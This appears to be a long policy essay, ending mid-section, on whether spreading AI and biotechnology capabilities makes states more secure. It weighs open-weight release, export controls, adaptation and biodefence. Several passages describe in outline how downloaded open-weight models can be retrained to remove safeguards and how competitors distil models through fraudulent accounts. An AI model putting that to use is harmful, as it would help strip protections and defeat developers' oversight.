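# Do Widely Shared Biological and AI Capabilities Make a State More or Less Secure?

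## What is shared, with whom, and what security means

Advances in artificial intelligence and biotechnology produce medicines, software and scientific results, and they also give a state new ways to protect itself and others new ways to attack it. Both fields have become much cheaper to enter. The first human genome took thirteen years and $2.7 billion to sequence, but by 2024 a laboratory could sequence one in under a day for about $600 (Patrick and Barton, 2024, *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*). A leading AI model still costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but copying a finished one costs almost nothing. The spread of a capability to more states, firms, groups and people is usually called diffusion. Some governments expect to be safer when many others have these capabilities, while other governments expect to be safer when few do.

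That disagreement is partly about facts and partly about loosely defined terms. "Sharing AI" can mean publishing a paper or shipping large numbers of chips. "Security" is also ambiguous, because a policy that makes a country safer from a rival's army may leave it more exposed to a criminal gang.

### Dual use

A capability is dual-use when the same knowledge, tool or skill can be used for attack as well as for protection or commerce. This definition covers even a hand axe, but the term matters most when the possible harm is large and the two uses share nearly all their steps.

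In software, for example, repairing a program and breaking into it start with the same search. The defender and the attacker both have to read the code and find the mistake, and both will usually want to confirm that an intruder could exploit it. Their work differs only after that, when one writes a patch and the other mounts an attack. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws the software's maintainers do not yet know about. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme that gives the model to selected defenders, it said that the same abilities make such a model both dangerous and valuable for fixing software. It wrote that the model's skill at finding flaws came from its general ability to understand and modify complex code, which suggests that a developer would struggle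 to remove the dangerous part and keep the useful one.

In biology, the tools include gene editing (changing DNA at a chosen place), gene synthesis (making DNA to order from a written sequence) and, more recently, AI models that design proteins. The start-up EvolutionaryScale announced one such model, ESM3, in June 2024. ESM3 was trained on more than 2.7 billion proteins and proposes new ones in response to a prompt. Researchers want such tools for vaccines, treatments and industrial enzymes, but Patrick and Barton worry that the same techniques could make a virus more transmissible or more lethal.

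Putting a biological design to use takes materials, equipment and practical skill. People cannot judge a designed molecule by looking at it, as they can a paragraph or a picture, and checking it may take laboratory work. The National Academies' *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) raises this difficulty in relation to safety testing of AI models that design molecules. The same difficulty slows a would-be attacker and gives a government more places to intervene than it has with code.

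### What changes hands, and whether it can come back

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and used to turn an input into an output. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. People often loosely call these models open source, although most developers don't release the training code and data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that drew on experts from more than 30 countries. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and users send requests through a chat application or their own programs. The provider can monitor requests, refuse them, or close a user's account.

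These two forms differ most in what happens after a mistake. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can change it for everyone the same day. An open-weight release is permanent. If a site that distributes models deletes its copy, casual users will be stopped, but determined ones will find the file elsewhere. The developer can't make anyone install a corrected version, and further training can remove the original's safeguards. The developer also can't see who is using the model, because a firm that runs it on its own machines leaves no billing record with anyone.

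Other things that states and companies share fall between these extremes.

| What is shared | Can the sharer withdraw it later? |
|---|---|
| Published knowledge | No |
| Data | No, if recipients have copies; yes, if they may only work on it inside a secure system |
| Design tools | No, if users can download them; yes, if they run on the provider's servers |
| Open weights | No |
| Hosted access | Yes, though users keep whatever they have already learned or saved |
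| Chips and laboratory equipment | Rarely; the supplier can stop repairs, updates and the next shipment |
| Trained people | No; a government can only influence where they work next |

Much of present policy relies on controlling physical goods. An exporter cannot easily recall a chip, but chips age, and a buyer cut off from the next generation falls behind. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a list of policies published in July 2025, proposed location checks on advanced chips to catch those that end up in the wrong country. These checks can detect a diversion but not reverse it. In biology, the closest equivalent to hosted access is ordering DNA from a company, which can screen the sequence and the customer and refuse the order. A laboratory with its own synthesis machine may face no such outside screening.

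Theft can move an item from one row of the table to another. A thief who copies a closed model's weights effectively has an open-weight model, which may be better than any that is publicly available. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but cited research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### Who receives it, and three kinds of security

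The possible recipients are rival states, allies, states with little capability of their own, criminals and terrorists, and defenders at home. The defenders include hospitals, banks, water companies, public health laboratories and the often unpaid people who maintain widely used software. Many owners of critical infrastructure have little money, so they may go without a defensive tool if it costs too much.

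Threats deter some of these recipients less than others, because a group that hopes for the end of the world may not fear the exposure and retaliation that states generally fear. Patrick and Barton quote Lawrence Kerr, a former US health official, as saying that American intelligence had at one point counted 3,000 named apocalyptic groups. That count is based on the groups' beliefs and is little evidence of their competence. The record of bioterrorism is modest so far. A cult in Oregon sickened 751 people with salmonella in 1984, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to carry out an anthrax attack a decade later. It is unclear how much new tools would have helped them.

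A provider of hosted access can choose among these recipients, at least roughly. A publisher of open weights reaches all of them at once.

"Security" has at least three meanings in this debate. The traditional one is safety from attack by other states. The second is safety from mass harm by small groups, which comes up constantly in discussions of engineered disease. The third is freedom from coercion by foreign governments or companies that could threaten to cut off something the country depends on. A single transfer may increase one kind of security while reducing another.

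Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, can make a state more secure in one way and less secure in another. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that K3 came within three points of the best closed American model on one widely used index. Suppose a health ministry in a country with no leading AI developer builds its services on a hosted American model. The US government or the company hosting the model could then switch those services off. If the ministry runs K3 on its own servers instead, nobody abroad can do that, and patient records stay there, so the ministry has more freedom from coercion. But an extortion gang can download the same model, remove whatever safeguards it has, and use it to attack the ministry's hospitals, which reduces the ministry's safety from small groups. The size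 of that reduction is uncertain. K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on tests of cybersecurity skill, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, so its score on a general index overstates what the gang has gained.

In August 2026, 60 percent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, took the figure from a congressional report that raised concerns about eventual American dependence on China. Beijing cannot take back a model that an American firm has already downloaded, so its leverage would have to come from withholding the next version, or from the technical standards and political assumptions that Rogin and Frankel fear will become embedded in the world's software.

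### Offence, defence and the security dilemma

Much of the older theory about safety from other states goes back to the American political scientist Robert Jervis. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the means by which a state tries to increase its own security decrease the security of others. States seldom have a defence like a householder's window bars, which protect the owner without threatening the neighbours. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast, cut off any trade and isolate any colony, whatever the British intended. Germany built a fleet in turn, and Britain saw it as a weapon that could only be meant for attack.

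Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is the offence-defence balance, which he tests by asking whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar its opponent spends on forces for attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 cents offsets a dollar. One side adds $100 million of arms, the other restores its position with $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and so on, until total new spending approaches $200 million. In general, if each reply costs a fraction *r* of the move before it, the total approaches $100/(1 − *r*) million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, spending rises from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million and keeps growing without limit, which is an arms race. Jervis also asked whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to wait. Where striking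 first is better, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

The other variable is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy only the defensive kind, and an aggressor gives itself away by what it buys. Combining the two variables gives Jervis's four cases:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
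| States cannot tell offence from defence | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists but is milder, and states can often all be reasonably safe. Most of history resembles this. |
| States can tell offence from defence | No dilemma, but attack may succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently and will get some warning. | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces. |

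Before the First World War, governments believed that attack had the advantage, and they behaved accordingly. Trenches and machine guns actually gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thought that the decade would have been doubly stable if leaders had understood their own weapons. Beliefs about the balance between attack and defense can therefore do damage whether or not they are true. This matters for technologies whose balance nobody has yet measured well.

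Biotechnology currently seems closest to the doubly dangerous case. Defensive work is hard to tell from offensive work because the materials, equipment and knowledge behind a vaccine or a disease-surveillance programme can also serve a weapon, as Lakshmy Ramakrishnan argues for ORF Middle East. Even a vaccine stockpile could serve either purpose. Jervis classed the defence of cities against nuclear missiles as mainly offensive, since a state whose own people are safe can strike with less fear of retaliation, and a secret vaccine might arouse the same suspicion. There is less evidence on whether offence has the advantage over defence. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that it does in biosecurity and that AI may increase the advantage. Between states, this is partly offset because germs infect both sides and cannot hold territory, which is why many strategists long considered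 them of little military use.

AI used on software also belongs in the top row, since the same model can help someone repair a system or break into it. Its column is undecided, because Bengio and colleagues call the balance between attack and defence uncertain. What people do with a flaw after finding it may matter as much as finding it. A published patch, an offline backup or an old program rewritten in a safer language threatens nobody, but a private store of unpatched flaws does pose a threat. AI could therefore make it somewhat easier to tell whether a state's posture is defensive, if states chose to publish the flaws they find.

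Jervis's theory is about states that watch and respond to one another. A terrorist group does not stand down because its target has adopted a reassuring posture, so only the part of the theory about the relative costs of attack and defense applies to safety from small groups. Little of the theory applies to freedom from coercion.

### Four strategies, usually mixed

Governments and their advisers have developed four broad strategies. Wide sharing means letting a capability spread and relying on many defenders and on societies hardened against misuse. Dominance means staying ahead of rivals and blocking their access to what they need to catch up. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening punishment or by making the act unlikely to succeed; theorists call the second method denial. Controlled access means giving a capability only to vetted users, or to defenders before anyone else.

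Few governments follow just one of these approaches. The US federal government's 2025 plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, calls for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and the White House's summary of it opens with a "race to achieve global dominance". The plan also encourages open-weight models, but it restricts access to some biological materials. Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that the support for open models surprised some observers, because members of the administration had worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. The plan supported open models as a means to dominance, on the grounds that they could become global standards and so had "geostrategic value", provided that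 they were American.

A year later the most popular open models were Chinese, and the mixture had become harder to maintain. In August 2026 the White House told American companies that its new voluntary safety tests would exclude open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to people who spoke to The Straits Times (*China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). At the same time, some officials in Washington were considering restrictions on those models.

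## The case for sharing widely

Companies that build on open-weight models had argued against such restrictions a few weeks earlier. On 24 July 2026, twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir and the security firm CrowdStrike, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter aimed at American policymakers. Most of it concerns cost and competition, but the signatories also argue that many independent defenders will find and fix more security flaws than a selected few. People who favour wide sharing usually also say that stopping the spread of a capability takes intrusive enforcement and concentrates power, and that a well-prepared society can live with capabilities it cannot contain. Some biologists make a similar case for spreading the means to detect disease and make medicines. Each claim depends on a different premise, so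 showing that one is wrong does not refute the others.

### Many defenders

The signatories assume that attackers will have advanced AI whatever happens, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. A hospital's security staff can run a downloaded model on their own systems without waiting for a provider to grant them access, and without sending confidential code to another firm's computers. The signatories' precedent is open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and which the US military also uses.

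Supporters of sharing also think openness makes the models safer. Outsiders can study an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, while a closed model may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can see. If a country depends on a few closed models, each one is a single point of failure. The comparison with open-source software is weaker here, though, because a researcher who catches a model misbehaving generally can't say which of its weights to change, whereas a volunteer who finds a mistake in a program can usually point to the faulty lines and propose a repair.

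The argument works only if wide access produces repairs faster than break-ins. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, offer some historical support in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Fuzzers, which bombard a program with unusual inputs until it breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. They became standard tools for defenders, who had deeper access than attackers to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes were rougher. When self-spreading malware arrived, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at risk, because these lack the capacity to defend themselves. Free access to a model would not solve this by itself, since a small hospital would still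 need someone to install the patches.

Nvidia and its co-signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". These positions are hard to reconcile, because a government that waits for a model to do demonstrated harm can't then recall it, and can only protect the likely victims. The argument that wide sharing equips many defenders therefore depends on society being able to harden itself. The letter includes no measurement of how much defenders have gained. The signatories also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and several others publish or host them.

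### What it would take to stop the spread

In her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees with her opponents that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some groups would attempt them, and that nobody can reliably prevent them at present. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore keep dangerous models out of most people's hands indefinitely. She mainly criticizes a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposed keeping such models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models.

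Her objection arises because training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Training it cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a capability that takes $100 million to build today would take $100,000 in six years. By 2024, 29 organisations had used more computing power to train a model than GPT-3 had needed.

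Toner therefore distinguishes watching the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any moment, from denying everyone a fixed capability, such as the ability to engineer smallpox in a garage. Watching the frontier requires a government to monitor a small number of enormous computing clusters, while denying a capability requires it to monitor more people every year. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective. In AI, she writes, a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

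Kapoor and Narayanan also compare AI with nuclear weapons. Containing nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and even then it was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. They argue that AI has no equivalent, because the core techniques are well known and other states can match a leading model within months. A government determined to stop AI capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open weights, and then hosted access to capable models. It would also need to license new releases, and might end up controlling which research scientists can publish. They challenge anyone who proposes restrictions to say where these would stop, and whether researchers would still be free to move between countries.

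Advocates of wide sharing point to the 1990s, when the US government put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This example suits their argument because encryption mostly protects the people who use it. They also mention dynamite, which suits it less well because Americans accepted a lasting expansion of federal surveillance after a wave of terrorist bombings.

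This argument assumes that no chokepoint exists, which is only partly true. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips in a frontier cluster. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves want governments to screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials, which would make no sense if there were nothing physical to control. The argument is strongest against trying to keep a fixed level of AI capability away from small groups permanently, and much weaker against a policy of slowing a rival state's frontier models.

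The worry about power concerns both government and companies. Licensing would let officials decide who may build, publish and study, and new technologies would give them reasons to extend that authority. Kapoor and Narayanan see an early sign of this in the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Closing off open models would also leave a critical technology with the few firms that can afford to make a leading model. Open weights only partly solve this problem, because being able to use a model doesn't give people the ability to produce the next one. A health ministry running Kimi K3 would still depend on Moonshot or another large developer for a newer model.

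### Hardening society instead

Toner criticises opponents of restriction who stop at this point. If containment fails, the dangerous capability will still spread, so something else has to reduce the harm. She proposes that governments use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available.

Suppose a leading developer's tests show that its newest model can break into the software that controls a power grid. At first, only a few companies can build such a model, and they keep it on their own computers. The cost of matching it then falls. Some months or years later a comparable open-weight model appears, and soon a criminal can run it at home. Everyone concerned has early notice of this threat, so in the meantime the government could warn grid operators and help them rework their security, developers could use the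 new model to build defensive products, and emergency planners could prepare for a large attack. For a biological capability, the work would include stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. Toner says she is no expert in either field and means these as a sketch.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open equivalents, which she supports for limited periods. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people make a biological weapon. On her reading, the buffer for models that would help novices make known pathogens had begun by April 2025, because forecasters could already see such models coming.

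Bernardi and colleagues give the hardening work a more exact structure. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability while holding fixed how far it has spread. The comparison they draw is with climate policy, where building sea walls is a separate task from cutting emissions. An AI system is developed, then it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. Controls on models work on the first two steps. Adaptation works on the rest, as in their example of terrorists who use AI to attack critical infrastructure:

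| Type of adaptation | What it reduces | Measures against an attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The chance that anyone attempts the attack | International agreements to trace and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders |
| Defence | The chance that an attempt succeeds | AI that finds and patches flaws; networks for sharing warnings |
| Remedy | The damage after it succeeds | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |

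Avoidance includes the threat of punishment, so it overlaps with deterrence. Remedy is the most distinctive part, because it still helps when every attempt to stop the attack has failed. Society has to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice, and measuring the results. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience". They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models.

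Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants societies to start building defences before any particular threat appears. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) introduced "d/acc", which stands for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. Buterin (2025) returns to the idea in *d/acc*, proposing to speed up technology generally but favour inventions that help people defend themselves and that spread power rather than concentrate it in "a singular elite". His models are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where people long lived beyond the reach of lowland states. The signs of progress he lists include open-source vaccines that others can verify and a growing interest in clean indoor air.

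Buterin treats what Jervis calls the offence-defence balance as something that investment can change. His proposal also depends on Jervis's other variable, whether people can tell defensive tools from offensive ones. An air filter is clearly defensive, but a model that finds software flaws is hard to classify, and decisions about sharing are most needed for tools of that sort.

### Distributed biology

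Biologists were making a similar case long before today's AI. Drew Endy, then a bioengineer at MIT, chaired a study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, which finished in October 2003. In *Strategy for Biological Risk & Security*, Endy observed that people's ability to manipulate living things had outrun their ability to detect a new agent, understand how it works and respond. Governments were stockpiling specific remedies, such as a smallpox vaccine and an antibiotic for anthrax. He compared these stockpiles to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that failed in 1940, because an engineered threat might be one for which nobody had stockpiled a remedy.

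Endy began from three assumptions. Governments already couldn't control who had the tools and information to manipulate biology, and were unlikely to do better in future. Failed attempts to forbid access would do too much harm to medicine and science. And threats could come from nature, states, loosely organised groups or individuals, against any living thing that people depend on. A strategy built on these assumptions should aim for general capabilities, and he proposed to judge it by how many days each of three steps takes: detecting a new agent, understanding it, and delivering a response. An attacker might spend years preparing an agent that defenders would have to counter within weeks.

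He argued that a distributed network of users should hold part of that defensive capacity, as in computer security, where ordinary users have tools to notice and respond to attacks. He added that most users must have a stake in keeping the network working, a condition that enthusiasts sometimes leave out. He also admitted that the tools for a fast response, such as making DNA to order within a day, could help someone build the threat. Distribution would therefore also need professional training, codes of ethics and legal penalties.

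Twenty-two years later, Endy, Moront and colleagues (2025), in *Biosecurity Really*, returned to the same problem with newer technology in mind and gave examples of what central facilities do badly. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, people waited up to six days for results from centralised laboratories while the virus spread. When the United States promised Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries in 2021, Sierra Leone reportedly had only one working freezer cold enough to store them, and it already held an Ebola vaccine. Freeze-dried vaccines that need only water, paper tests that change colour, and machines that make a medicine within hours at the site of an emergency would reduce dependence on central facilities. Some of these technologies exist, but others, such as a kitchen appliance that makes medicines, are still speculative.

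The full Hoover Institution report, however, says that computer security needs both alert users and central coordination, and recommends the same for biology. It also argues that the United States should lead the world in biotechnology, which partly aligns it with the case for dominance. Of the four arguments, this one has the most modest premise. It requires tests and treatments to spread, which can happen without the tools for designing viruses spreading equally far. Spreading one without the other becomes harder as production becomes programmable, because a device that can make any medicine on demand may also be able to make harmful things.

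Openness may also give governments information. In *Tracking the spread of biological technologies*, the biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson (2008) saw no useful historical example of effective regulation of a technology that many people already had. He asked anyone proposing new controls to answer several questions first, including whether regulation would increase knowledge of threats or further obscure them. A rule that pushes hobbyists or small firms towards unregistered suppliers, for instance, leaves the authorities knowing less.

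The sociologist Abigail Coplin said in an interview with the National Committee on United States–China Relations that both countries are more secure when each knows what the other is doing, particularly with new techniques such as gene editing. American and Chinese biologists often studied together, and they exchange junior researchers and meet at the same conferences. American investigations of researchers' ties to China have made these contacts harder, as have Chinese rules on human genetic data.

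Contacts of this kind reveal much more about civilian work than about a weapons programme, which publishes nothing and sends nobody to conferences. *Biosecurity Really* reports that anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet weapons facility in 1979 and killed 66 people. Openness can still help a government judge what a rival's scientists can do, but it reveals little about the intentions behind a closed laboratory's work.

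### If the buffer lasts months and hardening takes years

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that society can harden itself in time. Suppose a capability becomes widely available six months after its first demonstration, and hardening takes three years. If work begins at the demonstration, the country is exposed for 30 months. Forecasting the capability a year before the demonstration cuts this to 18 months, if people act on the forecast. Delaying wide release by a year has the same effect, if the delay applies to attackers and defenders keep working. Doing both leaves six months. So by the logic of the adaptation buffer, temporary restriction is more valuable when hardening is slow.

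The length of the buffer is uncertain. Toner spoke of a couple of years, while Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Their shorter figure supports their claim that restriction gains little time, but it also leaves little time for the hardening they recommend. The gap may also vary by skill, since Kimi K3 lagged much further behind in cybersecurity than on the general index.

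There is better evidence that hardening is slow. Covid-19 gives rough estimates for two of Endy's times. The virus may have circulated for two months before anyone identified a human case, and the first vaccines took nearly a year to reach the public, although many governments and experts have since endorsed a target of 100 days. According to the Hoover Institution report, the US federal government spent nearly $28 billion on biodefence in the fiscal year 2023, on a broad definition that includes public health. Responsibility was divided among 15 departments, nine independent agencies and one independent institution. The report still concludes that "we do not yet have sufficient towers or walls worth guarding". CGSR (2026), which summarises a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Center for Global Security Research, records that many experts think America is more vulnerable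 to biological threats than ever before.

Kapoor and Narayanan say hardening has been delayed because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and private owners, and the US government is bad at all of this. The president alone, however, can restrict a few AI companies, and the costs fall on firms that the public already blames for the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restriction without preparation makes the eventual failure worse, because a single discovery that made training much cheaper would release the capability into a society that had not prepared. That is a good reason to harden as well as restrict, since restriction still provides a delay.

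Toner is more open about the possibility that her strategy fails. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She still thinks effort does more good when spent on preparation than on clamping down. That view is worth taking seriously, partly because much of the work also helps against threats unrelated to AI, so it can begin without a forecast of AI progress. The benefits also come in stages, since the first hundred hospitals to secure their systems are safer before the last hundred begin.

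The gap matters more in biology. A country can recover from 30 months of frequent cyberattacks, at great expense, if its hospitals have backups and its grid operators know how to restart. A single release of a pathogen that spreads between people could do irreversible damage in far less time. Bernardi and colleagues warn that adaptation is especially likely to fall short when a harm becomes permanent before institutions can react. Relying on hardening alone is therefore much riskier in biology, where the United States has also been slowest to prepare, than in most software.

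### What advocates of sharing would still withhold

Most of these advocates of sharing do not want everything published immediately. Toner values the present practice, in which developers keep their most advanced models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Kapoor and Narayanan accept voluntary testing before release if it gives defenders more time, and they consider export controls on chips a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually. The signatories of the industry letter, however, name no level of capability at which a developer should keep the weights closed.

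Buterin's reserve measure is the most drastic. Bitcoinist quotes him as saying that he would favour a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale computing hardware if he became convinced that legal liability was not enough. The largest machines would contain chips that stop working unless several international bodies sign an approval every week. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Requiring several signatories would prevent any one of them from using this control to run the machines alone, but the power would still be very centralised, even though Buterin advocates decentralisation.

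Endy and his colleagues think biotechnology will soon be too widespread for governments to rely only on limiting access to tools, but they would still forbid work on pathogens capable of causing a pandemic unless it is necessary for diagnostics, treatments or vaccines. The Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* summary calls this a "default-no" rule. How strict the rule is would depend on who decides what is necessary, because a laboratory that wants to study such a pathogen could often cite vaccine development as the reason. Endy and his colleagues also propose "bioaudits", in which private inspectors would certify laboratories, companies and universities much as accountants certify financial reports.

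## The case for staying ahead of rivals

Supporters of dominance worry more about another state, while advocates of wide sharing mostly write about terrorists and criminals. In July 2026, days after Nvidia and its co-signatories published their letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement that his primary concern was an authoritarian government, most probably China's, building more powerful AI than the United States has. He feared that it could then gain permanent military superiority, or repress its own people more deeply than any government has before. His secondary concerns were cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that behave in ways nobody intended.

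The ranking matters for policy on open weights. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry. Rules about publishing weights would not affect such a model. He accepts that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse, but he opposes banning American firms from using Chinese ones, because the terrorists and criminals who might misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He says a ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. His own proposals would also help Anthropic commercially by limiting what its Chinese competitors can build and copy, which is a good reason to check his argument step by step.

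### Why second place might be permanent

The argument starts from Amodei's forecast, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI will soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A government with 100 million such workers could assign 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research, drone production and other work. He suggests that a state three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

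Military leads usually fade as other states copy the technology. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, suggests that a lead in AI might instead keep growing, because each generation of AI can help design the next. He also doubts that the usual checks on a dominant state would work. Powerful AI might find hidden nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches. A regime might also use surveillance and propaganda to get its way without ever creating a clear moment for nuclear retaliation. Other countries could build drones and cyber defences, but he thinks these would fail without AI of comparable power. Inside an authoritarian state, AI could replace the people a ruler has always needed to carry out orders, some of whom refuse.

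If this is right, an American lead also protects countries that could never build a counterweight themselves. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips, intelligence and AI-based defences, and deny chips to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and he hopes the benefits would draw in countries that are less naturally aligned with it.

Every step in this argument is uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that it has four steps and that each has a 70 per cent chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The whole argument then has about a 24 per cent chance of being right, so a critic could fairly say that the conclusion is probably wrong. Amodei argues that the stakes are too high to gamble on nuclear deterrence surviving. A one-in-four chance of permanent domination would justify expensive precautions, but not all of them, and particularly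 not any that made a war more likely.

### Keeping the lead

The strategy depends on a shortage of computing power. For more than a decade, developers have made models more capable largely by training them with more computing power, and the gains have followed predictable patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points out that developers also need chips to run finished models for customers and to discover better methods through experiments.

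Talented engineers can only partly make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose a new training method doubles what each chip can do. A developer with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of another 100,000, and a rival with 10,000 gains the equivalent of another 10,000, so if both learn the method, the first still has ten times as much computing power. But the rival can also reach last year's level of ability for half the price, so chip limits help a country stay ahead without keeping a capability rare, as Toner argued. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching leading American models at lower cost, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that its success made the controls more important.

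The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chinese manufacturers have no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits. Anthropic wants to close the loopholes that let them buy and service older equipment. The company cites an analysis finding that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Tarun Chhabra (2025), of Anthropic, told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within America's control that could let China close the gap.

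Anthropic is less consistent about whether Chinese companies are also short of money. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said that China had engineers, power and capital, and lacked only hardware. But the 2028 paper says that Chinese labs lack the revenue and capital to compete. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also attributes the shortage of computing, particularly at start-ups, to limited capital as well as export controls. If money is scarce too, the controls explain less of America's lead, and loosening them would help those start-ups less than Anthropic fears.

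The controls also have gaps. American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company can legally train a model on restricted chips in a South-East Asian data centre. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

Developers can also get around the shortage through distillation. A developer sends huge numbers of questions to a competitor's model, often through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and trains its own model on the answers. This takes much less computing than training from scratch. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not past them. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that these operations are illegal, and American developers to share information about them with one another and the government. Distillation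 still takes some computing, so tighter chip limits would hinder it too. Amodei's secondary concern is misuse, and to address it he proposes mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

### The same race in biotechnology

In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a bipartisan body created by Congress, made a similar argument about biology. China has treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for 20 years and is quickly approaching dominance, according to CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*. The commission gave the United States three years to act, half of which have now passed, and warned that it might never recover if it fell behind.

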